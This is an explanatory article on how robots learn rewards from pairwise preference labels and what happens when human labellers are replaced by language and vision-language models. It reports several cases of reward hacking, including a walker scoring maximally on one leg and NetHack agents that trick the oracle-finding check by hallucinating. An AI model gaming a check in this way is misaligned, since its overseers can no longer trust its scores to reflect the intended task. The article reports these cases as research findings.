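# AI Feedback in Place of Human Labels for Robot Reward Learning, and What Label Errors Do to the Learned Objective

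## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot when nobody can write its goal as a formula. A labeller compares two stretches of the robot's behaviour and records which is better. A neural network, called the reward model, learns from many such records to assign a number to each situation the robot meets, and the robot learns by trial and error to maximise the total. The first labellers were people, or computer programs standing in for people. Researchers now often use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. All of these labellers make mistakes. How a mistake affects the robot's behaviour depends on the steps that turn labels into a reward and the reward into behaviour, which are much the same for every kind of labeller.

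### The drawer task

In one task from Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated manipulation tasks that researchers use as a common test, a robot arm has to open a drawer. At every time step, the arm's controller receives a *state*, a list of 39 numbers describing the scene. These numbers cover the hand's position, how far the gripper is open, the objects' positions and orientations, the same quantities one step earlier, and the goal position (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-World+*). The controller then outputs an *action* of four numbers, three for moving the hand and one for the fingers. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network.

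After each action the controller receives a *reward*, a single number. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. Only the reward defines success, so if it is high whenever the hand hovers near the handle, the arm will learn to hover there.

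### Why rewards written by hand go wrong

The obvious reward for the drawer is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm moves at random and may never touch the handle, in which case every reward is 0 and it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add terms for partial progress, such as closeness to the handle or the distance the drawer has moved. Each term needs a weight, and a badly chosen weight can let the arm earn more reward by staying at the handle than by pulling it. On a physical robot, someone also has to measure these quantities. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, mention accelerometers for detecting that a door has opened and thermal cameras for pouring.

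In practice, people design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications that explained how their reward was chosen. In all eight, researchers had picked a formula and then adjusted it by hand until the learned driving looked satisfactory. Meta-World's developers also rewrote many of its original rewards after users reported problems with them, according to *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021). On a pick-and-place task, the old reward rose to around 1,200 at success, while the new one stops at 10. When McLean and colleagues trained the PaCo algorithm on the same ten tasks under both versions, it succeeded 26% of the time with the old rewards and 74% with the new.

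A robot can also score highly under a hand-written reward while behaving in a way nobody wanted. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged walker reached the maximum score on a standard benchmark while walking on one leg. Better reward-writing tools have not removed the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes systems in which language models write reward code and revise it after each round of training. These rewards typically outscore human-written ones by a wide margin. The paper also reports on simulated humanoids learning to walk and crawl, scored by the *reference reward*, which comes with the simulator and is usually written by hand. Nine of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the reference reward, and the two human raters, both co-authors of the paper, judged all nine unnatural. In a check that did not depend on the raters' judgement, pre-programmed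 movements that hopped while facing backwards, or rocked in place, scored about as well.

### Asking which of two attempts is better

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither specify nor demonstrate. So they showed people pairs of clips, each clip one or two seconds long. The viewer picked the better clip, marked the two as equally good, or said they couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In less than an hour, with 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour they had no formula for.

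The record of one such judgement is a *preference label*, and each stretch of behaviour being compared is a *segment*. A segment can be as short as a single image, as in *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), or as long as a whole attempt at a task, as in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022).

Comparisons can still be hard to make. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people compared a real robot's attempts to move toast onto a plate. One attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and the other might use the spatula but drop the toast. People have to say which is better overall even when neither clearly is, and their answers are noisy.

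### The Bradley-Terry model

A label contains a winner and no quantities. To get from winners to rewards, Christiano and colleagues used a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let R(A) be the return of segment A, here simply the sum of the reward model's outputs over its steps, without discounting. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

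The probability that one option is preferred over the other depends only on the difference between their returns. Equal returns give each option a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives the option with the higher return a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predicted probabilities agree with the labels as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. For one pair it is

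loss = −y · ln P(A preferred to B) − (1 − y) · ln P(B preferred to A)

where y is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. Training lowers the average loss over all labelled pairs.

Suppose the gripper pulls a drawer open a few centimetres in segment A and hovers above the cabinet in segment B. A half-trained reward model gives the segments returns of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.82. The loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, if the label is A, and −ln 0.18, or 1.70, if the label is flipped to B.

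The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is as large as the gap between the label and the predicted probability. When the model gives the correct preference a probability of 0.82, the right label pushes the difference up with a gradient of size 0.18, and a flipped label pushes it down with one of size 0.82, about four and a half times as large. This imbalance grows as the model becomes more certain. At a difference of 5, the right label adds less than 0.01 to the loss and a flipped one adds about 5. Per label, a flip therefore does the most damage on an obvious pair that the reward model already ranks correctly.

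The Bradley-Terry model implies that people almost never choose the wrong segment when the other is far better, but people sometimes press the wrong key even in clear cases. To limit the effect of such errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability of either choice then cannot fall below 5%, so no single label can contribute a loss above 3.0.

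### The PEBBLE loop

Labelling and learning take turns. PEBBLE is a version of this loop that gets by on fewer labels than its predecessor, and later work on AI labellers reuses it. It begins with a phase in which nobody labels anything. The arm earns an internal reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, because two clips of random twitching would give a labeller nothing to judge. After that the cycle runs as follows, with the settings that Lee and colleagues used for the drawer:

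1. The arm acts under its current policy, and the program stores every step in a memory called the replay buffer.
2. After every 4,800 steps the program draws 128 pairs of ten-step segments from the buffer. By default it looks for pairs on which the reward model's prediction is close to 50–50.
3. The labeller marks the better segment in each pair, and the labels join all the earlier ones.
4. The program refits the reward model, a set of three small networks, to the whole collection.
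5. It goes back through the buffer and replaces the reward of every stored step with the one the new model gives.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on the stored steps, and the arm acts again.

Step 5, relabelling, gives the method part of its name. Reusing old experience greatly reduces the robot time needed, but the stored steps carry rewards from earlier models. If an early model gave high rewards for hovering and the current one does not, the buffer would still reward hovering unless its steps were relabelled. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need far more of it. On a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling made a large difference and that the exploration phase added to the gain. The choice of pairs in step 2 had a less consistent effect. It helped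 on the harder tasks but hardly at all on the simple ones, and Christiano and colleagues, who picked pairs on which their networks disagreed, found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

Labels shape the reward, the reward shapes the policy, and the policy determines which clips are in the buffer for the labeller to see next. In the drawer task, early clips show an arm reaching in various directions. Once the reward favours reaching the handle, the clips show hands at the handle, and the labels begin to separate good pulls from bad ones.

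Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without this renewal by collecting all the labels at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Fresh labels fix such gaps only if the buffer contains behaviour that reveals them. If a faulty reward model scores hovering highly, the buffer fills with hovering, and a labeller comparing two hovering arms cannot choose one that pulls.

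### What comparisons cannot settle

Adding 10 to the reward model's output at every step does not change the probability or the loss when both segments are the same length. For example, if two ten-step segments have returns of 2.0 and 0.5, each gains 100, and the difference between the new returns of 102.0 and 100.5 is still 1.5. Labels on segments of equal length therefore cannot be used to identify the added constant, however many are collected, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread.

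The constant is harmless when every attempt lasts equally long, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. If the attempt ends as soon as the drawer is open, a large positive constant rewards the arm for taking longer to open it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what comparisons leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. If the labeller compares complete attempts and errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the reward can still vary in two ways. Steps that can never occur may have any reward, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ may include an added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state that has the same value at every starting point. Over a complete attempt, the added terms cancel except for a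 fixed amount, so they do not change the ranking of policies.

Labelling errors can help a robot learn the scale of the reward. If a labeller errs often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones, the frequency of the errors shows how far apart two segments are, whereas error-free comparisons show only their order. Skalse and colleagues conclude that perfect comparisons carry less information about the reward than comparisons with this particular kind of noise.

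When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking of them may not determine which policy is better. Suppose a slow pull always opens the drawer halfway, while a jerk opens it fully half the time and otherwise slips off. Knowing that open is better than half-open, and half-open is better than shut, does not determine whether to pull or jerk. With perfect labels, the training loss also keeps falling as the rewards grow, so something other than the labels has to limit their size. PEBBLE uses a function that squeezes each network's output into the range from −1 to 1.

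### The scripted teacher and the price of human labels

Early experiments seemed to need little human labelling. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. The simulated robot tasks needed 700 labels and the Atari games 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. In PEBBLE's trials with people, 50 to 200 comparisons and at most an hour were enough to teach tricks such as waving a leg.

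Lee and colleagues allowed more comparisons for the drawer task, either 25,000 or 50,000. At three to five seconds each, these would take a person between 21 and 69 hours. The results were averaged over ten training runs, so labeling all of them would take ten times as long.

Real robots need fewer comparisons, but people have to watch whole attempts. Torne and colleagues collected 239 to 325 compared pairs per task for their own method, which gets several labels from each pair. The ordinary method gets one overall label per pair, so they collected 800 to 1,625 pairs to give it the same number of labels. For folding shorts, they stopped before the label counts matched because the cost was too high.

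Researchers therefore use a *scripted teacher*, a program that adds up the reference reward over each segment and picks the one with the higher total. It answers instantly and for free, and researchers can then score the finished policy on the same reward. PEBBLE's drawer results relied on a scripted teacher. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences uses scripted teachers instead of people because of cost.

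A program that is always right is a poor model of a person, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built teachers with specific faults:

| Teacher | How it departs from the perfect one |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Draws its answer at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Flips 10% of its answers, whatever the pair |
| Skipping | Discards a pair when neither segment reaches a minimum total |
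| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the last steps of each segment |

On the four-legged walking task, teachers that could declare a tie or skip a pair led to better policies than a perfect teacher that always had to choose. Teachers that were noisy or made mistakes often led to poor policies.

Results with a scripted teacher do not always predict results with human labels. On the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful. But on one task human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

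*SPEAR* (2026) argues that testing with a teacher that has access to the true reward is unrealistic, because the method is meant for tasks where no such reward is available. The teacher's labels also reproduce any flaws in its reference reward. A program labelling the two-legged walker by the benchmark's own formula would not penalize one-legged walking, whereas 200 human comparisons were enough to train it to walk on both legs. Wang and colleagues kept the PEBBLE loop but replaced the labeller with a vision-language model, which requires neither a reference reward nor hours of a person's time.

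## Replacing the human labeller with a model

AI labellers first replaced people in the training of chatbots. Developers had been training chatbots by the same steps as robots, except that people compared two answers to a request instead of two clips. For chatbots, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the answers are text, a language model can read both and pick one.

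### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot at Anthropic without any human labels about harm. People wrote 16 short principles and a few worked examples of how to apply them, and they still provided the labels for helpfulness.

In the first stage, an overly helpful chatbot answers a harmful request, then criticises and rewrites its answer four times, each time using one principle drawn at random. A fresh language model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. This stage produces no labels, but it gives reinforcement learning a starting point near the desired behaviour.

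Labelling happens in the second stage:

1. The new chatbot writes two answers to a harmful request.
2. A separate language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the two answers as options A and B. One of the principles asks which answer is less harmful.
3. The program reads off how probable each letter is as the feedback model's next word, and rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.
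4. The result, for example 0.7 for A, becomes the label.

The researchers made 182,831 labels this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and fitted one reward model to the lot.

A label of 0.7 replaces y in the cross-entropy loss, which is then lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.7. This corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Labels closer to 0.5 correspond to smaller differences. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than rounding every answer to 0 or 1. They also had the feedback model reason step by step before answering. The reasoning usually ended with a clear choice, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 helped. This limits the reward difference corresponding to any one label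 to about 0.41.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished chatbots and judged those trained on AI labels more harmless than those trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it seems, because the human labels and the evaluation followed different standards. The human labels came from an earlier project whose instructions asked only about harm, and workers following them had often rewarded evasive refusals. For the new comparison, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that engage with a request and explain the objection.

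Chatbots trained for too long on the AI-labelled reward became harsh, or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of their answers to harmful requests.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The Google team, which is not the team that wrote PEBBLE, had the company's PaLM 2 language model relabel pairs from existing collections of human comparisons. They then trained one set of reward models on the human labels and another on the AI labels.

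The prompt for PaLM 2 contains instructions, sometimes a few solved examples, and then a text with two candidate responses. PaLM 2 first writes out its reasoning. The program appends this reasoning to the prompt and reads the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word. The program then repeats the query with the candidates swapped and averages the two results, because language models tend to favour the response in one position regardless of its content.

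On summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the policy trained with AI labels to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the policy trained with human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators preferred the two policies about equally when comparing them directly. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained with AI labels, 76% from the one trained with human labels, and 64% from the baseline. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

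The same experiments provide preliminary evidence on how much label quality matters. The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs and the smallest on 63%. When the smallest model did the labelling, evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, three points less than with the largest model's labels, a difference that could be chance. In a separate trial with two policies that differed only in how well their labels agreed with people, the better labels produced a significantly better policy, but Lee and colleagues caution that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion. The 78% agreement figure is slightly inflated because the test included only summary pairs on which the human labeller had been confident.

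### How far the replacement has gone

AI feedback is now used for more than preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes developers using it to replace or supplement human comparisons. They also use the same judging set-up to evaluate finished models, and to reward answers that meet a written rubric in fields where no program can check the answer.

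A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), accepts that AI labels can match human ones on tasks such as summarization and dialogue. It treats the AI labeller's probability of preferring an answer as a stand-in for the human probability, and raises the questions of how close the stand-in is to human judgement and how its bias affects later training. The review also covers 2026 work that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data and proves conditions under which the combination recovers what people prefer. In such methods, human labels still serve as the standard that the AI labels have to meet.

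Models have replaced human labellers less completely in robotics. Torne and colleagues still had people compare their robot's attempts in 2026, and PrefVLM, a method for simulated robots, sends some pairs of attempts to a person to compare.

### Motif: a language model labels a video game

A language model cannot label a robot's behaviour unless someone turns the behaviour into words. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) uses a setting where the words already exist, the dungeon game NetHack, which reports events in short messages such as "The door opens." A message appears on 10–20% of the game's screens.

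The researchers collected messages from games played by agents at many stages of training. They then had Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, compare the messages in pairs. They prompted it to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages, and answer 1, 2 or neither. They treated "neither" as a tie in the loss. Before using the fitted reward, they set low values to zero to filter out noise from bad labels. They also reduced the reward for a message each time it recurred in the same game, so that an agent couldn't keep collecting reward by repeating one event.

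An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent rushed down the stairs into levels it was too weak for. The other agent killed more monsters and stayed alive longer. Llama 2's preferences reward actions like opening a door, whose benefits come much later, so the agent doesn't have to discover the connection by trial and error. The score still had some influence, because the messages came from agents that had been learning to maximise it.

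In another task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Nobody had made progress on this task without human demonstrations, but agents trained on the sum of the task reward and the Llama 2 reward succeeded about 30% of the time. They almost never left the first level. They waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it, and ate the corpse, which made them hallucinate. Then they stood beside another monster without attacking it until it looked like the oracle, and the game's success check accepted this. The Llama 2 reward had made these agents good enough at surviving to discover the trick, which agents trained on the task reward alone never found.

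Klissarov and colleagues also reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. With the new wording, the agents went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. Small changes in the labels had altered the reward model enough to produce a different strategy, although the two prompts performed about equally well on the ordinary score task.

### RL-VLM-F: a vision-language model compares images

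Robot states do not come with text descriptions, and some, such as the shape of a half-folded cloth, are hard to put into words. Wang and colleagues' method, RL-VLM-F, therefore shows the labeller images. It runs the PEBBLE loop with a few changes. Each segment is a single image, and the program draws pairs at random instead of choosing ones the reward model is unsure about. The reward model also takes images as input, while the policy still receives the state as a list of numbers from the simulator. For the drawer task, the program requests 40 labels every 4,000 steps, up to a limit of 20,000.

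Each label takes two queries. The first gives the vision-language model both images and asks what each one shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The second contains no images. It repeats the questions with the model's answers and asks for a single line: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the answers are uncertain or report no difference. Only the description of the goal changes from task to task. For the drawer, it is "to open the drawer". Asking for the label in a single query lowered success on three of the four tasks tested.

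Pairs marked −1 do not enter the training data. Motif instead treats such answers as ties, which pull the two rewards together. That is reasonable if the segments are equally good, but the −1 in this prompt also covers cases where the labelling model could not tell. Treating those cases as ties would teach the reward model that the segments are equally good, even though the labelling model never judged them to be.

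Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks:

| Task | What the policy has to do | Label limit |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 10,000 |
| Open Drawer | Pull a drawer open | 20,000 |
| Soccer | Push a ball into a goal | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | Sweep a cube into a hole in the table | 20,000 |
| Fold Cloth | Fold a cloth along its diagonal | 500 |
| Straighten Rope | Pull a rope straight by its ends | 12,000 |
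| Pass Water | Move a glass of water to a mark without spilling | 12,000 |

Google's Gemini-Pro labelled six of the tasks. It did badly on the cloth task, so OpenAI's GPT-4V labelled that one instead, but a usage quota limited GPT-4V to 500 labels.

For comparison, the researchers trained policies on four other rewards that need only a goal description and images. One was a score from 0 to 1 that the same vision-language model gave to each image. Two measured the similarity between the image and the goal text, one using CLIP and the other BLIP-2. The fourth, RoboCLIP, measured the similarity between a video of the attempt and the text, and was used only on the three Meta-World tasks (drawer, soccer and sweeping). A scripted teacher served as the expected upper limit.

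RL-VLM-F beat the four alternatives on every task. It also matched or beat the scripted teacher on six of the seven tasks, all but Fold Cloth. "Matched" means that the learning curves, averaged over five training runs, looked similar, so modest differences could have gone unnoticed.

On Sweep Into, the method did better than the scripted teacher. The researchers suspect this is because the reference reward favours grasping the cube, although pushing it is enough. If they are right, some of the labels that count as errors on this task were better than the "correct" ones. In general, though, the labels were far from perfect, as later measurements of their accuracy confirm. An ideal reward would rise steadily during an expert's run through a task, but the reward learned from these labels rose and dipped many times. On the drawer and soccer tasks, it was still highest when the task was nearest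 completion.

### Why comparisons did better than scores

The same vision-language model produced both the comparisons and the scores in this experiment, in equal numbers and with the same two-query prompt style. The drawer task shows why the results differed. Early in training, nearly every image contains a closed or almost closed drawer, and the vision-language model scored most of them 0. The reward model learned to output 0 everywhere because that minimised its error on those scores, which left the arm with no reward to maximise.

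Suppose one image shows the drawer open by one centimetre and another shows it open by three. The model may score both 0 because neither shows the finished task, but it can still pick the second when asked which is closer to the goal. A comparison also doesn't require the model to use the scale consistently over thousands of separate queries. Scores become noisy when the same state gets 0.3 in one query and 0.5 in another, whereas a comparison puts both images in the same prompt.

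One experiment with language models gave the opposite result. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 rate each summary from 1 to 10 during training and used the rating directly as the reward. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model fitted to comparisons from the same small labeller. Differences between this set-up and the drawer experiment probably explain the conflict. Lee and colleagues averaged all ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single number the model wrote, so two poor summaries could still get slightly different scores. They also fitted no reward model to the scores. Their comparison-based reward model was trained on summaries written before policy training began, and it became less reliable as the policy's summaries changed. RL-VLM-F avoids that problem by collecting new labels throughout training.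 The drawer result is therefore evidence against fitting a reward model to coarse scores, and weaker evidence against scoring in general.

### Other ways to turn a model's judgement into behaviour

Researchers use the term "AI feedback" for several arrangements, in which label errors take different routes to the policy:

| Form | What the model supplies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise labels | Which of two segments is better | A reward model learns from the labels |
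| Ratings | A grade from a short list, such as bad, average or good | A reward model learns to reproduce the grades |
| Raw scores | A number for each segment | The number is the reward, or a reward model learns to predict it |
| Text-image similarity | How closely an image matches a sentence | The similarity is the reward |
| Reward code | A program that calculates the reward | The program runs at every step |
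| Direct policy training | Which of two segments is better | The policy learns from the labels with no reward in between |

ERL-VLM is an example of the second kind. RoboReward and Robometer belong to a newer group of models that are trained on robot videos in advance so they can judge tasks without new labels.

**Similarity rewards** score how well an image matches a text description, without asking a model questions. CLIP has two networks, one for text and one for images, that turn their inputs into vectors with the same number of dimensions. Training on captioned pictures makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the reward. To teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, they rewarded similarity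 between the current image and the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling".

Much of an image has nothing to do with the task, so they added a correction. A second sentence describes the scene without the goal, here "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the vectors of the goal sentence, the second sentence and the image, all scaled to length 1, and let proj(s) be the point nearest to s on the line through b and g. The reward is

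R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

The reward is the plain cosine similarity when α is 0, and counts only movement along the line from "robot" to "kneeling robot" when α is 1. Values in between mostly worked best.

The humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It managed hands on hips 64% of the time and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One of the researchers judged success, using the training run and the point in training with the highest CLIP reward. Only the largest public CLIP model was good enough. Realistic images also mattered. Training on a standard task in which a car has to climb a hill failed with the usual line drawing but succeeded once the hill and the car had textures.

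In tests by Wang and colleagues, CLIP rewards solved CartPole but none of the harder tasks. The method may have done well in the humanoid study and poorly in this one because a kneeling humanoid looks different from a standing one across most of the image, while moving a drawer a few centimetres changes very little of it.

**Reward code** avoids repeated queries because the language model writes the program once, and the program then gives the same answer every time. However, the code needs numerical inputs, such as the position of the drawer in centimetres, which simulators supply but cameras do not.

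**Direct policy training** leaves out the reward model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called PLARE. It starts from a fixed set of 2,500 recorded attempts per simulated task, about half of them successful. The program draws two segments and shows Gemini the first, middle and last image of each, using the same two-stage query as RL-VLM-F. Collecting 10,000 labels takes about ten hours.

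The training rule is the Bradley-Terry model with one substitution. In place of the return of a segment, it uses the log-probability that the policy would have taken the actions in it:

L(A) = α · Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

P(A preferred to B) = exp L(A) / (exp L(A) + exp(λ L(B)))

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, A is the segment the labeller preferred, and α and λ are settings that the researchers choose. Raising P means making the preferred segment's actions more likely compared with the other segment's. There is no reward to maximise and no trial and error. The success rates, in percent, on four Meta-World tasks were:

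| Trained on | Open Drawer | Sweep Into | Plate Slide | Open Door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.1 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
| CLIP similarity reward | 63.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| Reward model, as in RL-VLM-F | 67.4 | 65.1 | 49.0 | 65.2 | 61.7 |
| PLARE | 84.9 | 65.5 | 58.7 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| PLARE's rule with reference labels | 87.0 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 85.0 | 78.3 |

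PLARE and the reward model used the same AI labels, so the eight-point gap between them comes from what happened after labelling. Some of the gap may be due to tuning, since Luu and colleagues picked the best regularisation setting for PLARE on each task, and they note that the reward model might have needed more adjustment for fixed recordings. CLIP rewards also look better here than in the earlier tests, but copying the recordings alone succeeds about half the time.

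The last two rows are more relevant to label errors. Roughly 70% of the AI labels were right on each of three tasks, but correct labels would have added 18 points on Sweep Into, 14 on Open Door and only two on Open Drawer. The share of wrong labels alone therefore does not predict how much they reduce performance.

On a physical arm, PLARE had the highest success rate at picking up a banana and at opening a drawer, over ten trials each, using 100 recordings and 1,000 labels per task. The CLIP reward failed completely on both. The robot never practises under PLARE, so it cannot exploit a faulty reward as the NetHack agents did, but it also cannot discover better movements than those in the recordings.

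### Four reward sources side by side

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares pairwise labels, raw scores, reward code and similarity rewards in four settings: operating web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and the three Meta-World tasks from RL-VLM-F. The language model Llama 3 handled text, and PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model, handled images. The policies never received the true reward.

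Pairwise labels were the only source of reward that worked in all four settings. Raw scores came close on the web pages, where episodes are short, but fell far behind in NetHack. Similarity rewards did worst. With reward code, policies succeeded 0% of the time when the language model worked from camera images alone, and 79% of the time when it also received an expert demonstration. When GPT-4o, a stronger model, chose the actions itself, it did about as well as the label-trained policies only on the web pages, so a model that cannot do a task may still be able to judge it.

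Policies trained on AI labels scored slightly higher on average than policies trained on human-designed rewards, 89.9 against 86.3, but the Meta-World results in that average depended on fine-tuning the labelling model. Without fine-tuning, PaliGemma's labels produced a policy that succeeded at Sweep Into only 15% of the time, although Gemini-Pro's labels had outperformed the scripted teacher's on the same task. Success rose sharply after PaliGemma was fine-tuned on about 100 images of the task with captions by GPT-4o. The Meta-World prompt also had the model judge separately whether each image satisfied the task, which is closer to scoring two images than to comparing them.

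Two further results show when the labels stop being useful. When Klissarov and colleagues altered the colour code in Wordle, the language model's preferences had little relation to good play. In NetHack, they replaced Motif's discount for repeated messages with a prompt that discouraged repetition. This worked if the labeller kept judging new behaviour during training, but performance collapsed when all the labels were collected at the start.

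### What these experiments take for granted

RL-VLM-F assumes that an image, or a short sequence of images, shows how well the task is going. This holds for opening a drawer, but not when success depends on how hard the gripper squeezes a glass or on something that happens between frames.

The simulated scenes also made judging easier than it would be with a physical robot. For the three Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent in the images, so the labeller saw only the drawer, the ball or the cube. They moved the camera to put the object near the centre, and started the gripper close to it. The cloth and rope tasks began with the material already in the robot's grip. With a physical robot, someone would have to erase the arm from each image using editing software, which the researchers suggest but did not try.

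A labeller that cannot see the arm cannot mistakenly reward the gripper for hovering near the handle. It also cannot distinguish a gripper that has nearly reached the handle from one on the far side of the table, since the drawer is shut in both pictures. Starting the gripper beside the object makes this less of a problem, because the arm is then likely to move the drawer by accident early on. A policy that rams the drawer open would also look the same as one that pulls it gently.

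Gemini-Pro, GPT-4V, Llama 2 and PaliGemma have long been superseded, so the success rates show what labellers could do in 2023 and 2024. Even then, replacing Gemini-Pro with GPT-4V on Fold Cloth improved the policy considerably with the rest of the method unchanged. Newer work does not always use the strongest labellers, however. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) consider the best models too expensive for the thousands of labels a training run needs. They deliberately use small models, replace the two queries with one, and accept that more of the labels will be wrong.

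## What counts as a wrong label

A label is wrong only relative to some standard, and researchers working on the same task do not always use the same one. Wang and colleagues scored labels on Meta-World images using the reward that comes with the environment, which includes terms for bringing the gripper to the object. Müller and Kudenko wrote their own rule, under which the better image is the one with the object closer to its goal, and the gripper's distance from the object matters only if the object is in the same place in both images. The same label on a pair of drawer images can therefore be correct in one paper and wrong in the other.

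### Four things that look like noise

Papers on robot learning tend to call every departure from the reference reward "noise". At least four different things hide under that word:

| What happened | Drawer example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The labeller misses that the gripper slipped off the handle | A closer look or a better camera angle |
| Near-tie | One drawer is open 3.0 cm and the other 3.1 cm | Nothing worth the effort; the labeller needs an "equal" button |
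| Conflict | One drawer is open further, but the other arm still holds its handle | A decision about which matters more |
| Disagreement | One user wants the drawer opened fast, another wants it opened gently | A choice of whose wishes the robot follows |

**Mistakes** are easy to make when watching robots. In *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), two people compared 200 pairs of robot attempts, and their choices matched a score built from separately recorded events, such as retries and collisions, 80% of the time. In some of the mismatches, the people had overlooked a brief retry or a harmful event. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) estimates the rate of careless answers by giving the same person the same question twice. This doesn't catch an event that the person misses both times, and a changed answer may reflect nearly equal options rather than carelessness.

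**Near-ties** look like clear preferences in the data when the labeller has to choose. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people supplied 500 comparisons for each of two Meta-World tasks and had no tie option. Scripted teachers have the same problem, because a reference reward rarely gives two segments exactly equal totals. A more detailed standard separates more pairs that people consider equal. For pairs of successful attempts that human evaluators had called equivalent, the RoboGrade score, which subtracts points for retries and minor harm, reproduced only 35% of the ties, while a score based on progress alone reproduced 83%.

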